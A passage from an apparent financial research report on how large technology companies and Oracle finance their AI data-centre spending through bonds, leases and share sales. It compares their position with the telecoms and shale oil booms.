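If a tenant leaves and hasn't guaranteed the building's full value, the landlord and its lenders bear the loss. Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt funds hold the riskier parts of this debt. According to 金融界, Moody's expects most large technology companies to be able to carry more debt, while more of the risk moves to the banks and funds that finance data centres.

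If a company stopped signing leases now, its lease debt would still rise for several years as landlords finished the buildings it had already agreed to rent. Meta, for example, will not start paying rent on Hyperion until 2029.

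## How much will bond and share investors supply?

Investors bought about $254 billion of bonds from the four companies and Oracle in the first ten months of 2026, roughly twice the total for 2025. The four companies still pay only slightly higher interest rates than the US government, so bond investors would probably lend them more. Shareholders have been less patient. Alphabet's shares had their worst day on record in October, and technology shares fell again in November, but there is no sign that either fall made a company cut its spending plan.

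### How many bonds the companies have sold

The five companies' bond sales in the United States had reached $182 billion by 30 October, according to Atkins (2026) in *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*. Amazon and Alphabet also borrow heavily in other currencies. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, includes those bonds and reports sales of $99 billion for Amazon, $80 billion for Alphabet, and $25 billion each for Meta and Oracle. Adding the $25 billion that Microsoft raised on 29 October, which Brill omits, brings the total to $254 billion.

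Gerut's *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’* (2026) reports that the same five companies borrowed about $121 billion in 2025. Larger totals include other borrowers, such as data-centre developers and chip companies (EconoTimes, *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026*, 2026).

| Source | Borrowers | What it counts | 2025, $ billion | 2026, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
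| S&P, from The DESK | US hyperscalers | debt they issue directly | 70 | 115, first quarter only |
| Atkins | four companies and Oracle | bonds sold in the US | 93 | 182, to 30 October |
| Gerut for 2025, Brill plus Microsoft for 2026 | four companies and Oracle | all bonds | 121 | about 254, to October |
| EconoTimes | AI-related borrowers | investment-grade bonds | not given | about 368 |
| Federal Reserve, from EconoTimes | advanced computing generally | public bonds and some private placements | not given | more than 680, to October |

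Only figures in the same row are comparable. By S&P's count, the companies borrowed 64% more in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. Comparing S&P's $115 billion for that quarter with Gerut's $121 billion for 2025 would wrongly suggest that they borrowed slightly less. The quarter was unusual because Amazon raised $37 billion and €14.5 billion in a single week in March.

Most companies sell new bonds partly to repay old ones, so investors can reuse the money they get back. **Net supply**, which is new bonds minus repayments, is therefore a better measure than total sales of how much extra money investors must find. The five hyperscalers have had few old bonds to repay, so nearly everything they sell adds to net supply. They sold about $375 billion of bonds from the start of 2025 to October 2026, and Brill finds that their debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024.

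The main indexes of US investment-grade corporate bonds contained very roughly $8 trillion of debt in 2025. The $182 billion that the five companies sold in the United States is only about 2% of that, but a much larger share of the market's growth. If the market grows by 5% to 10% a year, it adds a net $400 billion to $800 billion of debt, and the five companies would account for about a quarter to nearly half of that.

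Lichtenberg reports that, according to the Federal Reserve, advanced computing's share of investment-grade bond sales by nonfinancial companies rose from less than 6% in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. Hyperscalers and data-centre developers accounted for about a third of the 2026 growth in worldwide bond sales, a total that includes sales by governments and banks, 金融界 reports.

Investors also have a lot of new money to lend. Gerut cites figures from the asset manager Breckinridge showing that nearly $500 billion flowed into taxable bond funds in 2025 and that foreign investors bought about $304 billion of US corporate bonds. But the hyperscalers have to compete with other borrowers for this money. Brill notes that US companies of all kinds issued $1.9 trillion of bonds between January and August 2026, 30% more than a year earlier.

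Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach its lowest point in 2027, at about −$200 billion. Investors have already lent the companies more than that in 2026, so lending a similar amount again could cover the shortfall. But the forecast comes with a projection that EBITDA will grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, and Brill's employer, the asset manager Invesco, may own the companies' bonds. The shortfall also excludes dividends.

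### Why a fund manager may have to stop buying

A fund manager who likes Amazon's bonds may still be unable to buy more of them. Under US law, a mutual fund that calls itself diversified can put no more than 5% of its assets into any one company, though this limit applies to only three quarters of its portfolio. Many managers set tighter limits, and state laws restrict how much insurers can lend to a single borrower.

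A $10 billion bond fund that can invest at most 2% in any one company can hold up to $200 million of Amazon's bonds. If it already holds $150 million and Amazon doubles its debt, the fund would need $300 million of the bonds to keep the same share of that debt. The limit stops it at $200 million, so Amazon has to find another buyer for the remaining $100 million. A limit on the whole technology sector can stop the fund from buying even sooner, because buying Meta's bonds leaves less room for Amazon's.

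Index funds, by contrast, hold bonds roughly in proportion to how much each company has borrowed, so they buy more of Amazon's debt as it grows. Many other managers keep their holdings close to the index because investors judge them against it. Demand therefore rises with borrowing for a while, until large numbers of managers reach their limits. There are no public figures on how close they are.

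Some investors hold back because of price. In March, the chief investment officer of the $143 billion North Carolina pension system told Gerut that it owned less hyperscaler debt than its benchmark index because the extra yield was too small. A company could attract such a buyer by offering a higher yield, but not a fund that had reached its limit.

Companies can also look for new groups of buyers. Alphabet sold a 100-year bond in February, when very long bonds appealed to pension funds and life insurers that have payments to make decades from now. It has since borrowed widely outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026) reports that Alphabet had issued $35.8 billion of foreign-currency bonds by its latest quarterly filing, or 44% of its total for the year. In November it sold its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars.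 That month it also sold US$4.2 billion of bonds in Canada, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026).

Borrowing abroad reaches investors who buy only in their own currency, but these markets can be small. Early orders for Alphabet's Hong Kong and Singapore bonds came to about US$5 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). That would cover less than two weeks of the company's capex. Global funds also usually apply one limit to all of a company's bonds, whatever their currency.

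### What the bond market charges

Orders for a new bond are the quickest sign of demand, and they do not consistently suggest that investors were tiring of hyperscaler debt. Amazon's orders fell from 3.2 times the amount on offer in March to 2.5 times in a later sale, according to FactSet. But *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026) reports that Microsoft received orders for more than four times the amount it offered in October. *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (Kitson, 2026) reports more than €17 billion of orders for Alphabet's €6 billion sale in November.

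| Sale in 2026 | Amount offered | Orders ÷ amount | Total orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, March | $37 billion | 3.2 | about $118 billion |
| Amazon, by July | $25 billion | 2.5 | about $63 billion |
| Microsoft, October | $25 billion | more than 4 | more than $100 billion |
| Alphabet, November | €6 billion | more than 2.8 | more than €17 billion |

(The March total assumes that the ratio applies to the dollar bonds only.)

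The total value of Amazon's orders fell by almost half, a bigger drop than in the ratios. Investors had bought a large amount of Amazon debt only months earlier, so some may have had less room for more. Microsoft, by contrast, had not sold bonds since 2017. Demand seems to depend on how much of a company's debt investors already own.

Order books also overstate demand. Investors often ask for more than they want because they expect to receive only part of their order. Some of the early orders for Alphabet's Asian bonds came from the banks arranging the sale.

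Spreads are more reliable because they show what investors accepted. Microsoft's new ten-year bonds pay 5.55%, a spread of 0.65 percentage points over US government bonds. When it sold ten-year bonds in 2017, the spread was 0.85 points, but the interest rate was 3.3%. Microsoft's borrowing has become more expensive because government bond yields have risen, even though investors now ask for a smaller premium over them. On $25 billion of debt, the higher rate adds about $560 million a year in interest.

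Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the ten-year government yield passed 5.3% in October, its highest level since 2002. High yields make data centres more expensive to finance, but Brill says they also keep investors who care about total yield buying corporate bonds, even though the average investment-grade spread is less than 0.8 points.

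The market for very long bonds shows some signs of strain. The spread on Microsoft bonds due in 2057 widened by about 0.15 percentage points in October, to 0.74. Microsoft then had to offer a spread of 0.95 points on its new 30-year bonds. For its 40-year bonds, it initially suggested up to 1.35 points, about the same as on comparable bonds from Alphabet and Amazon, even though both have lower credit ratings, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026). Investors seem to want extra yield for taking so many long bonds at once, whoever issues them. But a slightly larger premium, like a downgrade, would cost the companies little compared with their capex.

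The cost of insuring against default varies much more between companies. The buyer of a **credit default swap** pays a yearly premium and receives compensation if the borrower fails to repay. InternetUA, citing Bloomberg, reports premiums of 0.54% of the insured debt for Microsoft, 1.16% for Meta and about 2.75% for Oracle. If lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, those premiums imply yearly default risks of 0.9%, 1.9% and 4.6%.

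Those probabilities are almost certainly too high. A default risk of nearly 1% a year is implausible for Microsoft, which has the highest possible credit rating and positive free cash flow. Insuring its debt also costs more than the 0.45-point spread on its new five-year bonds. Banks that have lent heavily to AI projects may be buying insurance to reduce their exposure, which would push up the price. The comparison between companies is more informative. Investors see Meta as about twice as risky as Microsoft, and Oracle as more than twice as risky as Meta.

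Bond investors are also becoming more selective. Brill reports that they increasingly want faster repayment, stronger lease protections and finished projects rather than ones under construction. Invesco is keeping money in reserve because it expects AI debt prices to fall. If other investors are doing the same, more money is available at higher yields than current sales suggest.

Prices could change faster than the companies' finances. In September and October, the Federal Reserve asked 23 contacts at banks, funds and advisory firms about risks to the financial system, and 87% named AI, up from 50% in May. Lichtenberg also reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that sell-offs can get worse when investors cannot tell who holds the risk. Bond spreads, which were still low in November, would give little notice of such a sell-off.

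### Alphabet's $84.75 billion share sale

A company that does not want more debt can sell new shares. In June 2026, Alphabet announced plans to raise $80 billion this way and increased the amount to $84.75 billion a day later. FactSet calls it the largest share deal by a listed company.

The $44.75 billion for general purposes such as AI capex includes a $10 billion private sale to Berkshire Hathaway. The $40 billion mainly for staff taxes comes from an at-the-market programme, in which a company sells shares gradually at the current price.

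The table estimates how much of Alphabet the new investors would own. Alphabet was worth about $3.6 trillion in March, according to Gerut, and about $4 trillion just before its shares fell in October. The estimates assume that Alphabet sells all the new shares at one of those two values. The table also compares the money raised with $200 billion, the midpoint of its 2026 capex plan.

| | Amount, $ billion | Stake if Alphabet is worth $3.6 trillion | Stake if Alphabet is worth $4 trillion | Share of 2026 capex |
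|---|---|---|---|---|
| General purposes | 44.75 | 1.2% | 1.1% | 22% |
| Mainly staff taxes | 40 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 20% |
| Total | 84.75 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 42% |

Existing shareholders gave up a little over 2% of the company to raise enough money for five months of capex. The general-purpose part of that money would last about 11 weeks at the third quarter's rate of spending.

The staff tax programme also dilutes shareholders. If an employee was due 100 shares and owed tax worth 40 of them, Alphabet's old method was to issue 60 shares to the employee and pay the tax in cash. Under the new method, it also sells 40 shares to investors and uses the proceeds to pay the tax. Alphabet keeps its cash, but the share count rises by 100 instead of 60.

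Selling shares can cost less than borrowing at first but more later if profit grows. At Microsoft's ten-year rate, $84.75 billion of debt would cost about $4.7 billion a year in interest before tax relief. The new shareholders' 2.3% of Alphabet's profit, at the third quarter's pace, comes to about $2.4 billion a year. Interest on the debt would be fixed and would end when the debt was repaid, but the new shareholders have a permanent claim on profit. If Alphabet's profit more than doubled, the shares would cost more than the debt.

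At a valuation of $3.5 trillion, Alphabet could raise $175 billion, most of a year's capex, by selling new shares worth 5% of the company. Investors might pay much less per share if they expected sales on that scale every year, so Alphabet could not rely on raising the full amount repeatedly.

Meta plans to sell $97.5 billion of new shares, which would cover about 70% of its 2026 capex. If Meta were worth $1.5 trillion before the sale, buyers of the new shares would own about 6% of the company afterward. Oracle raised $5 billion from shares in its last financial year. This year it plans to raise about $40 billion, roughly half from debt and half from shares.

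Suspending buybacks has a similar effect to selling new shares, because investors hold more shares and the company keeps more cash. The four companies and Oracle now spend $180 billion a year less on buybacks than at the peak in late 2021, based on the Advisor Perspectives figures. That reduction is more than twice what Alphabet raised in June. Because they have few buybacks left to end, any further money from shareholders will have to come mostly from new shares.

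### Did the autumn sell-off change any plans?

Alphabet's main class of shares fell by 12.6% on 29 October, the day after it reported weaker growth than analysts expected and a larger cash shortfall. The company lost nearly $500 billion of market value, according to *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (Miller, 2026). Four out of five companies in the S&P 500 index rose that day, so the fall was mainly specific to Alphabet.

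A broader fall came a week later, on 5 November, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, 2026). Reuters attributes the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026).

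Alphabet confirmed its capex plan of $195 billion to $205 billion the evening before its shares fell. It started selling euro bonds the following Monday and returned to the bond market twice more in November, so the fall did not stop it from raising money. Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan in October because suppliers were late, not because of its share price.

This is still weak evidence that the companies will ignore their shareholders. They usually revise their spending plans when they report quarterly results, and the next reports are due in early 2027. Alphabet and Amazon have said only that their capex will rise in 2027, so either could choose a smaller increase without appearing to cut anything.

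A lower share price mainly makes raising money by selling new shares more expensive, and it does not take any cash out of a company. After a fall of 12.6%, Alphabet must sell 14% more shares to raise the same amount. For the whole $40 billion staff tax programme, that would increase the dilution from 1.0% to about 1.1%, which is too little to affect Alphabet's spending. The same fall would be a much bigger problem for a company that depended on share sales for most of its capex.

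FactSet notes that Meta's shares rose 17% in the first half of July, when reports emerged that it might rent out spare computing capacity. This suggests shareholders will accept high capex more readily when they can see how it will produce revenue.

### Why shareholders have less power at Meta and Alphabet

Shareholders who dislike a company's spending can normally vote to replace its directors. At Meta and Alphabet they need the founders' support to do this, because the founders own special shares with ten votes each. According to the companies' 2025 filings, Mark Zuckerberg controls about three fifths of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control just over half at Alphabet.

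Suppose a company has 100 shares. Its founder owns 14 with ten votes each, and other investors own 86 ordinary shares with one vote each. The founder has 140 of the 226 votes, or 62%, with only 14% of the shares. If the company sells ten new ordinary shares, the founder still has 59% of the votes. It would have to sell 54 in total to reduce the founder to half the votes. Meta could therefore complete its planned share sale without threatening Zuckerberg's control. Page and Brin have a smaller majority, but Alphabet also has a class of shares with no votes, which it can sell without reducing their voting power.

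Founder control does not explain the whole building boom, since Amazon has ordinary voting rules and plans to spend more in 2026 than either Meta or Alphabet. Voting rules would matter more if share prices stayed low for years, because shareholders could eventually force a change at Amazon or Microsoft but not at Meta or Alphabet. Bond investors have influence whether or not a founder controls the votes, because they can refuse to buy new bonds.

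A founder may also give way without being forced to. In late 2022, after Meta's shares had fallen about three quarters from their peak, Zuckerberg cut more than 11,000 jobs and lowered the top end of the company's capex forecast for 2023.

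## What happened to companies that spent more than their operations brought in?

US telecoms companies and shale oil producers both spent more than they earned for years. Investors covered the difference until they stopped believing that profits would follow, and the companies then cut spending by half or more. Oracle has similarly run large deficits since its 2026 financial year, which ended in May, and bond investors now treat it like a junk-rated borrower. So far it has responded by raising its capex and getting customers and shareholders to pay for more of it.

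Lenders did not stop lending at a fixed ratio of debt to earnings in any of the three cases. Such ratios mattered mostly after expectations had changed, when they sped up the cuts.

### Oracle's deficit and downgrade

Oracle, which sells databases and business software, had a lot of debt before the AI boom. In 2021, a $15 billion bond sale led both Fitch and Moody's to downgrade it (The Star, 2021). Its capex was still modest then, but rose from 47% of operating cash flow in fiscal 2022 to 174% in fiscal 2026, according to Murugaboopathy and Dogra. In June, Oracle (2026) reported free cash flow of −$23.7 billion for the fiscal year, during which it raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity.

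When S&P gave Oracle a negative outlook in July 2025, it expected capex of nearly $27 billion in fiscal 2026 and slightly positive free cash flow. Oracle's capex was more than twice that. In July 2026, S&P cut the rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade, and admitted that it had underestimated how much the AI business would need, PPC Land reports. By then Oracle was planning capex of $90 billion to $95 billion for fiscal 2027, compared with the $60 billion S&P had expected. S&P raised its forecast of that year's deficit from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion. The forecast deficit rose by less than the capex because customers are paying for some of the equipment in advance.

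Estimates of Oracle's leverage vary widely. *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy* (Ranganathan) puts Oracle's reported debt of $129.5 billion at about 4.3 times EBITDA. S&P calculated 3.6x for May and expects a peak of 4.4x, just below its threshold. Moody's thinks leverage could temporarily approach 5x. In *AI Patient Zero*, the analyst Dubitsky (2026) estimates 9.3x and argues that Oracle's credit rating is six grades too high.

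Leases can account for a gap of that size. *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (中财网, 2026) reports that Oracle has $288 billion of data-centre leases that have not started. Spread over 17 years and discounted at 5%, they have a present value of about $190 billion. Adding that to Oracle's latest debt of $125 billion gives about 10.5 times current EBITDA. This measure is harsh because it counts the rent on unfinished buildings but none of the revenue Oracle expects from them, though it shows how much Oracle's rating depends on that revenue.

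The rating agencies have also been flexible about their leverage thresholds. S&P's threshold was 4x when it rated Oracle BBB, and S&P raised it to 4.5x after downgrading the company. Fitch said in February that sustained leverage above 3.5x could lead it to act, but it still rated Oracle BBB in August. Koharki (2026) argues in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* that S&P is too lenient.

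### What moved Oracle's borrowing costs

Bond investors reacted much faster than the rating agencies. In July they were already pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk than to investment grade, according to *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026). The yearly cost of insuring that debt against default has nearly doubled since then, based on the latest figure in *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, BriefTea's summary of a Reuters report.

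| Date in 2026 | Yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt for five years | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | 2.15% | Ranganathan |
| October | about 2.75% | InternetUA |
| 12 November | about 3.0% | Dubitsky |
| 1 December | 3.71% | 中财网 |
| 4 December | 3.85% | BriefTea |

S&P did not change Oracle's rating during these four months, and the company's reported debt fell by about $4 billion, so a debt ratio explains little of the increase. Some of the increase probably reflects the general fall in AI shares and bonds, and some reflects the growth in Oracle's leases, which stood at $260 billion in the summer.

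The increase on 4 December had a clearer cause, which was OpenAI's weak revenue. It was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal target, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨甲骨文信用風險指標升至新高 股價瀉逾9%*. Oracle's own accounts had not changed that day, but the cost of insuring its debt rose by 0.21 percentage points, and the yield on its bonds due in 2036 reached a record 8.91%. By comparison, Microsoft's new ten-year bonds paid 5.55% in October.

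Oracle depends on OpenAI far more than the larger cloud companies do. Dubitsky attributes about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion backlog, or roughly $300 billion, to OpenAI. Spread over five years, that would be $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's current revenue. Oracle's leases last 15 to 19 years, while its customers sign contracts for five at most. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would have to find new tenants or cover the rent itself.

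Oracle can point to strong demand for now. According to 华尔街见闻, management said on the September earnings call that customers had renewed or taken over every chip contract that expired in the quarter, at prices 20% higher than before, even though most of the chips were at least four years old. But these prices reflect a shortage of computing power, and a lease signed today will outlast several generations of chips.

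### Did Oracle cut its plans?

Oracle has kept its capex plan for fiscal 2027 but is relying less on debt to fund it. Debt made up about 90% of the outside money it raised in fiscal 2026 and will make up about half of the $40 billion it plans to raise in fiscal 2027. Oracle said in June that it would sell no more debt during calendar 2026.

Oracle's customers have become a large source of funds. By June, they had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware under its large AI contracts. In the quarter to August, Oracle's capex was $28.45 billion, or $17.97 billion after customer prepayments, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Customers therefore covered about 37% of it. In its September results, Oracle (2026) reported operating cash flow of $23 billion and free cash flow of about −$5 billion. If the prepayments all arrived in that quarter,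 free cash flow without them would have been about −$16 billion.

Selling new shares also diluted existing shareholders. Oracle sold $20 billion of stock in the same quarter, after its share price had roughly halved. The sale covered nine weeks of capex and equaled about 5% of the company's value, which was about $390 billion at the early August price of $129 a share. Alphabet's much larger share sale diluted its shareholders by a little over 2%.

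Oracle's planned New Mexico campus, Project Jupiter, could open late because of energy problems, not a lack of money. The gas pipeline it needs has slipped to February 2027 because the state twice refused the route, according to *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026). In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, a claim that events outside a company's control excuse it from a contract. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) links the notice to these energy delays. Oracle wants protection from paying rent if the campus misses its planned 2028 opening, and says it is not abandoning the project, according to *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* (Free Press Journal). Management said on the September earnings call that construction there was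 going well. If the campus opens late, postponing the rent would help Oracle's finances.

Developers feel some of the pressure before Oracle does. Dubitsky cites reports that an $18 billion loan for Project Jupiter has traded at 90 cents on the dollar, so the next developer to borrow on Oracle's credit will probably pay more. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl had withdrawn from a $10 billion Oracle project because of Oracle's debt and spending, though Blue Owl told Reuters that Oracle's debt was not the reason. The owner of a Michigan campus, apparently the same project, has since raised $14 billion from other investors by issuing debt on terms tied to Oracle's rating.

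Oracle will face a harder test in early 2027. S&P's forecast implies deficits averaging about $12 billion in each of the three quarters to May, and Oracle's timetable leaves about $20 billion of debt to sell between January and May. At a yield of 8.91%, that debt would cost about $1.8 billion a year in interest, compared with $1.1 billion at Microsoft's rate. Oracle could afford this, so the yield alone is unlikely to stop it from borrowing. A downgrade to junk would be more serious because many funds would have to sell Oracle's bonds. One more cut by S&P would probably not cause that, because Moody's and Fitch each rate Oracle one grade higher than S&P does and the main bond indexes use the middle of the three ratings. Management expects free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028.

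### Telecoms, 1996 to 2002

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened US local telephone markets to competition just as internet use was starting to grow quickly. Established phone companies and hundreds of new ones raced to lay fibre-optic cable. The industry's capex more than doubled in four years to a peak of roughly $120 billion in 2000, according to the trade association USTelecom.

Some of the builders had little revenue to support this spending. Level 3, a new fibre network company, spent about $5.6 billion on capex in 2000, when its revenue was $1.2 billion. WorldCom, a large long-distance carrier, spent about $11.5 billion, or about 150% of its $7.7 billion operating cash flow. Oracle's ratio in fiscal 2026 was a little higher.

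Many of the new carriers had negative EBITDA, so lenders could not have limited their debt to a multiple of it. They lent on forecasts of demand instead. A popular claim held that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about twelvefold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed that it was roughly doubling each year, which was still very fast growth but far from enough to fill the new networks.

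Weaker companies lost access to credit first. Technology shares peaked in March 2000, and by the end of the year few investors would buy bonds from new telecom carriers. Several carriers went bankrupt over the following months. WorldCom still sold $11.9 billion of bonds in May 2001, then the largest corporate bond sale in US history. It lost its investment-grade ratings a year later and filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 with about $41 billion of debt.

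WorldCom's accounts also show how little protection a debt ratio can give lenders. At the end of 2001, the company had about $30 billion of debt and reported EBITDA of $9.4 billion, for leverage of 3.2x. In June 2002 it admitted that it had recorded about $3.1 billion of the year's running costs as capex. Correcting this reduces EBITDA to $6.3 billion and raises leverage to 4.8x. Free cash flow stays the same, because the misclassification had added equal amounts to operating cash flow and capex. Free cash flow would therefore have been a better warning for lenders, at least for this part of the fraud.

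Michael Powell, then head of the US Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate in July 2002 that the telecom industry was struggling to pay down nearly $1 trillion of debt. By 2003, the industry's capital spending had fallen to less than $60 billion, half its peak. Level 3 stayed in business by cutting its capital spending 96% in two years, to about $0.2 billion in 2002.

Companies that did not need lenders cut back too. SBC, a regional phone company that later bought AT&T and took its name, reduced capex from about $13 billion in 2000 to just under $7 billion in 2002. Its operations brought in about $15 billion a year at the time, so it could have kept spending at the 2000 level without borrowing. It cut back because demand was too weak to justify the spending. Closed credit markets therefore explain only part of the industry's collapse in investment.

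### Shale oil, 2010 to 2020

Shale producers ran deficits for about twice as long. The consultancy Deloitte estimated in 2020 that the US shale industry's free cash flow had totaled −$300 billion since 2010. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a research group critical of the industry, counted −$189 billion between 2010 and 2019 for a narrower sample of 34 companies.

A shale well loses most of its output within a few years, so a producer has to keep drilling to maintain production. Owners of AI chips have a similar problem, since they must replace their equipment much sooner than owners of fibre cables.

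Many producers borrowed from banks against the oil in the ground. The bank estimated what the oil would earn, lent a fraction of that, and usually recalculated the limit twice a year. Suppose a producer has 10 million barrels that cost $40 each to extract. If the bank expects an oil price of $90, the reserves are worth $500 million before discounting, and at 60% the producer can borrow $300 million. If the bank lowers its price forecast to $50, the reserves are worth $100 million and the limit, still at 60%, drops to $60 million. A 44% fall in the expected price therefore cuts the producer's credit by 80%.

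Oil fell from about $107 a barrel in June 2014 to $26 in February 2016. Leverage at many producers rose from around 2x to more than 4x because their earnings collapsed. The number of rigs drilling for oil in the United States fell 80%, from 1,609 in October 2014 to 316 in May 2016.

Investors then came back. Producers raised roughly $30 billion by selling shares in 2016, when many of them were still losing money, and the rig count nearly tripled by late 2018. Lenders and shareholders had just suffered heavy losses, but they expected the next wells to be profitable because oil prices were recovering and costs had fallen.

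The second retreat began without a crash. After years of poor returns, shareholders in 2018 and 2019 started asking for dividends and buybacks instead of more drilling. By 2019 the deficit of the 34 sampled companies had fallen to $2.1 billion. The pandemic then completed the retreat. Occidental Petroleum, which had borrowed heavily to buy a rival, cut its 2020 capex plan by nearly half in two March announcements 15 days apart. Even when oil passed $100 in 2022, most producers kept their capex well below operating cash flow.

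### Did lenders stop at a fixed ratio?

| | Oracle | US telecoms | US shale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of deficit | two so far, counting fiscal 2027 | about five at the new carriers | about ten |
| Peak leverage | 4.4x forecast by S&P | 4.8x at WorldCom after correction, no meaningful ratio at many new carriers | above 4x at many producers in 2016 |
| Trigger | OpenAI's revenue has raised borrowing costs, but funding continues | falling share prices and weak demand from 2000, ratings cuts and fraud in 2002 | falling oil prices in 2014, poor returns by 2018, the pandemic in 2020 |
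| Speed of the cut | no cut so far | capex halved in three years | rigs down 80% in 19 months, then some plans halved within weeks |

Expectations of future revenue match when companies lost funding much better than a single limit on leverage does. Investors left shale when oil prices fell, returned when prices recovered, and began leaving again when a decade of drilling had earned them little. Under a single limit, the new telecoms carriers would never have received any money, and Oracle would have lost access to credit before shale producers with half its leverage did.

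This evidence is biased, though, because in all three cases lenders had agreed to fund the company through a deficit. A company that lenders turned away because of its debt ratio would not have built enough to become a famous example.

The effects of lenders' expectations and of debt ratios are also hard to separate. A lender who expects lower revenue will forecast lower EBITDA and therefore higher leverage, even if the company borrows nothing more. The lender might then refuse to lend because of a strict limit on forecast leverage, and an outside observer could not distinguish this from a refusal based on lower expectations alone. There is good evidence that lenders respond to expectations, but this does not mean that debt ratios are irrelevant.

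High debt makes a company more vulnerable when lenders change their minds. When borrowing limits fell, shale producers near theirs had to repay their banks, while producers with little debt could wait for prices to recover. Oracle is exposed too, because the interest rate on its $10 billion revolving credit, which works like an overdraft, depends on its credit rating. A downgrade would raise its interest costs just when other lenders were becoming nervous.

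### Where the four companies differ

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have much larger profits from older businesses than any of these borrowers had. Cash flow from those businesses alone would cover most of the four companies' 2026 capex. Level 3 had no such business, and a fall in the oil price hurt a shale producer's existing wells as much as its new ones. Disappointing AI sales would leave most of the four companies' advertising and retail income intact.

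They also started with little debt. FactSet finds that new borrowing at the four companies and Oracle rose from 9% of capex in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the year to mid-2026. The debt Oracle raised in fiscal 2026 equalled 77% of its capex, although some of it may have replaced older debt.

Oracle's way of replacing lenders would suit some of the four companies better than others. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet could ask cloud customers to prepay, at least while computing power is scarce. Meta has few such customers, so it would have to rely on its shareholders. S&P has lowered Meta's rating outlook to negative.

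SBC is probably the closest precedent for the four companies, because it had the cash to keep building but chose not to. If the four companies' managers lost confidence in AI demand, they could cut capex long before any lender refused them. But the companies could also keep spending longer than SBC did if they feared losing their older businesses to a rival with better AI.

The four companies' disadvantage is that they need much more money. Telecoms capex peaked at about $230 billion in today's money, and the four plan to spend about three times that in 2026. Brill forecasts a combined shortfall, including Oracle's, of about $200 billion in 2027, which is two thirds of what investors put into shale over a decade. A shale producer that lost its bank in 2016 could find a few funds willing to take the risk at a higher price. If bond investors became nervous about all the hyperscalers at once,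 few other investors would be large enough to replace them.

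## How long could the spending last without matching AI revenue?

If AI sales stopped growing but the four companies' older businesses kept growing, the companies could probably keep spending at the 2026 level for a decade or more. They could not keep raising their spending for long. If capex grew 25% a year, their combined net debt would pass one year's earnings around the end of 2028 and three years' earnings in 2031. If capex grew 70% a year, it would pass those levels around the end of 2027 and in early 2029.

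These dates come from an illustrative calculation explained below. AI revenue keeps growing in the main published forecasts, so they do not directly show how long the spending could last without matching revenue.

### What the published forecasts expect

Forecasts of the companies' cash flow have become much gloomier over the past year. Ma's *AI hyperscalers have room for ‘elevated debt issuance’* (2025) and 观点网's *美银预测超大规模云厂商2027年自由现金流约负1310亿美元* (2026) describe two forecasts by Bank of America. 中财网's *AI支出暴增拖累科技巨头自由现金流 2026年或转负* (2026) summarises bank analysts' expectations after the second-quarter results. CFO Dive reports a total from Visible Alpha, which compiles analysts' estimates. Saxena's *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (2026) describes a projection by the research firm Arete.

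| Forecast | Published | Companies | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, from Ma | December 2025 | four and Oracle | $632 billion in 2029 | about +$470 billion in 2029 |
| Bank analysts, from 中财网 | August 2026 | four | about $860 billion in 2026, nearly $1.2 trillion in 2027 | −$64 billion in 2026, −$144 billion in 2027, −$186 billion in 2028 |
| S&P Global Ratings | August 2026 | four, Oracle and SpaceX | more than $1.3 trillion by 2027 | negative in 2026 and 2027, no recovery until 2029 |
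| Visible Alpha, from CFO Dive | 2026 | four and Oracle | $5.3 trillion through 2030 | not given |
| Arete, from Saxena | September 2026 | four | $1.8 trillion through 2028 | about −$600 billion in total, counting only cash from underlying businesses |
| Bank of America, from 观点网 | November 2026 | hyperscalers | not given | near zero in 2026, −$131 billion in 2027 |

In 2025, Bank of America forecast that the four companies and Oracle would reach a combined capex of $632 billion in 2029. The four alone plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, which would pass that level three years early.

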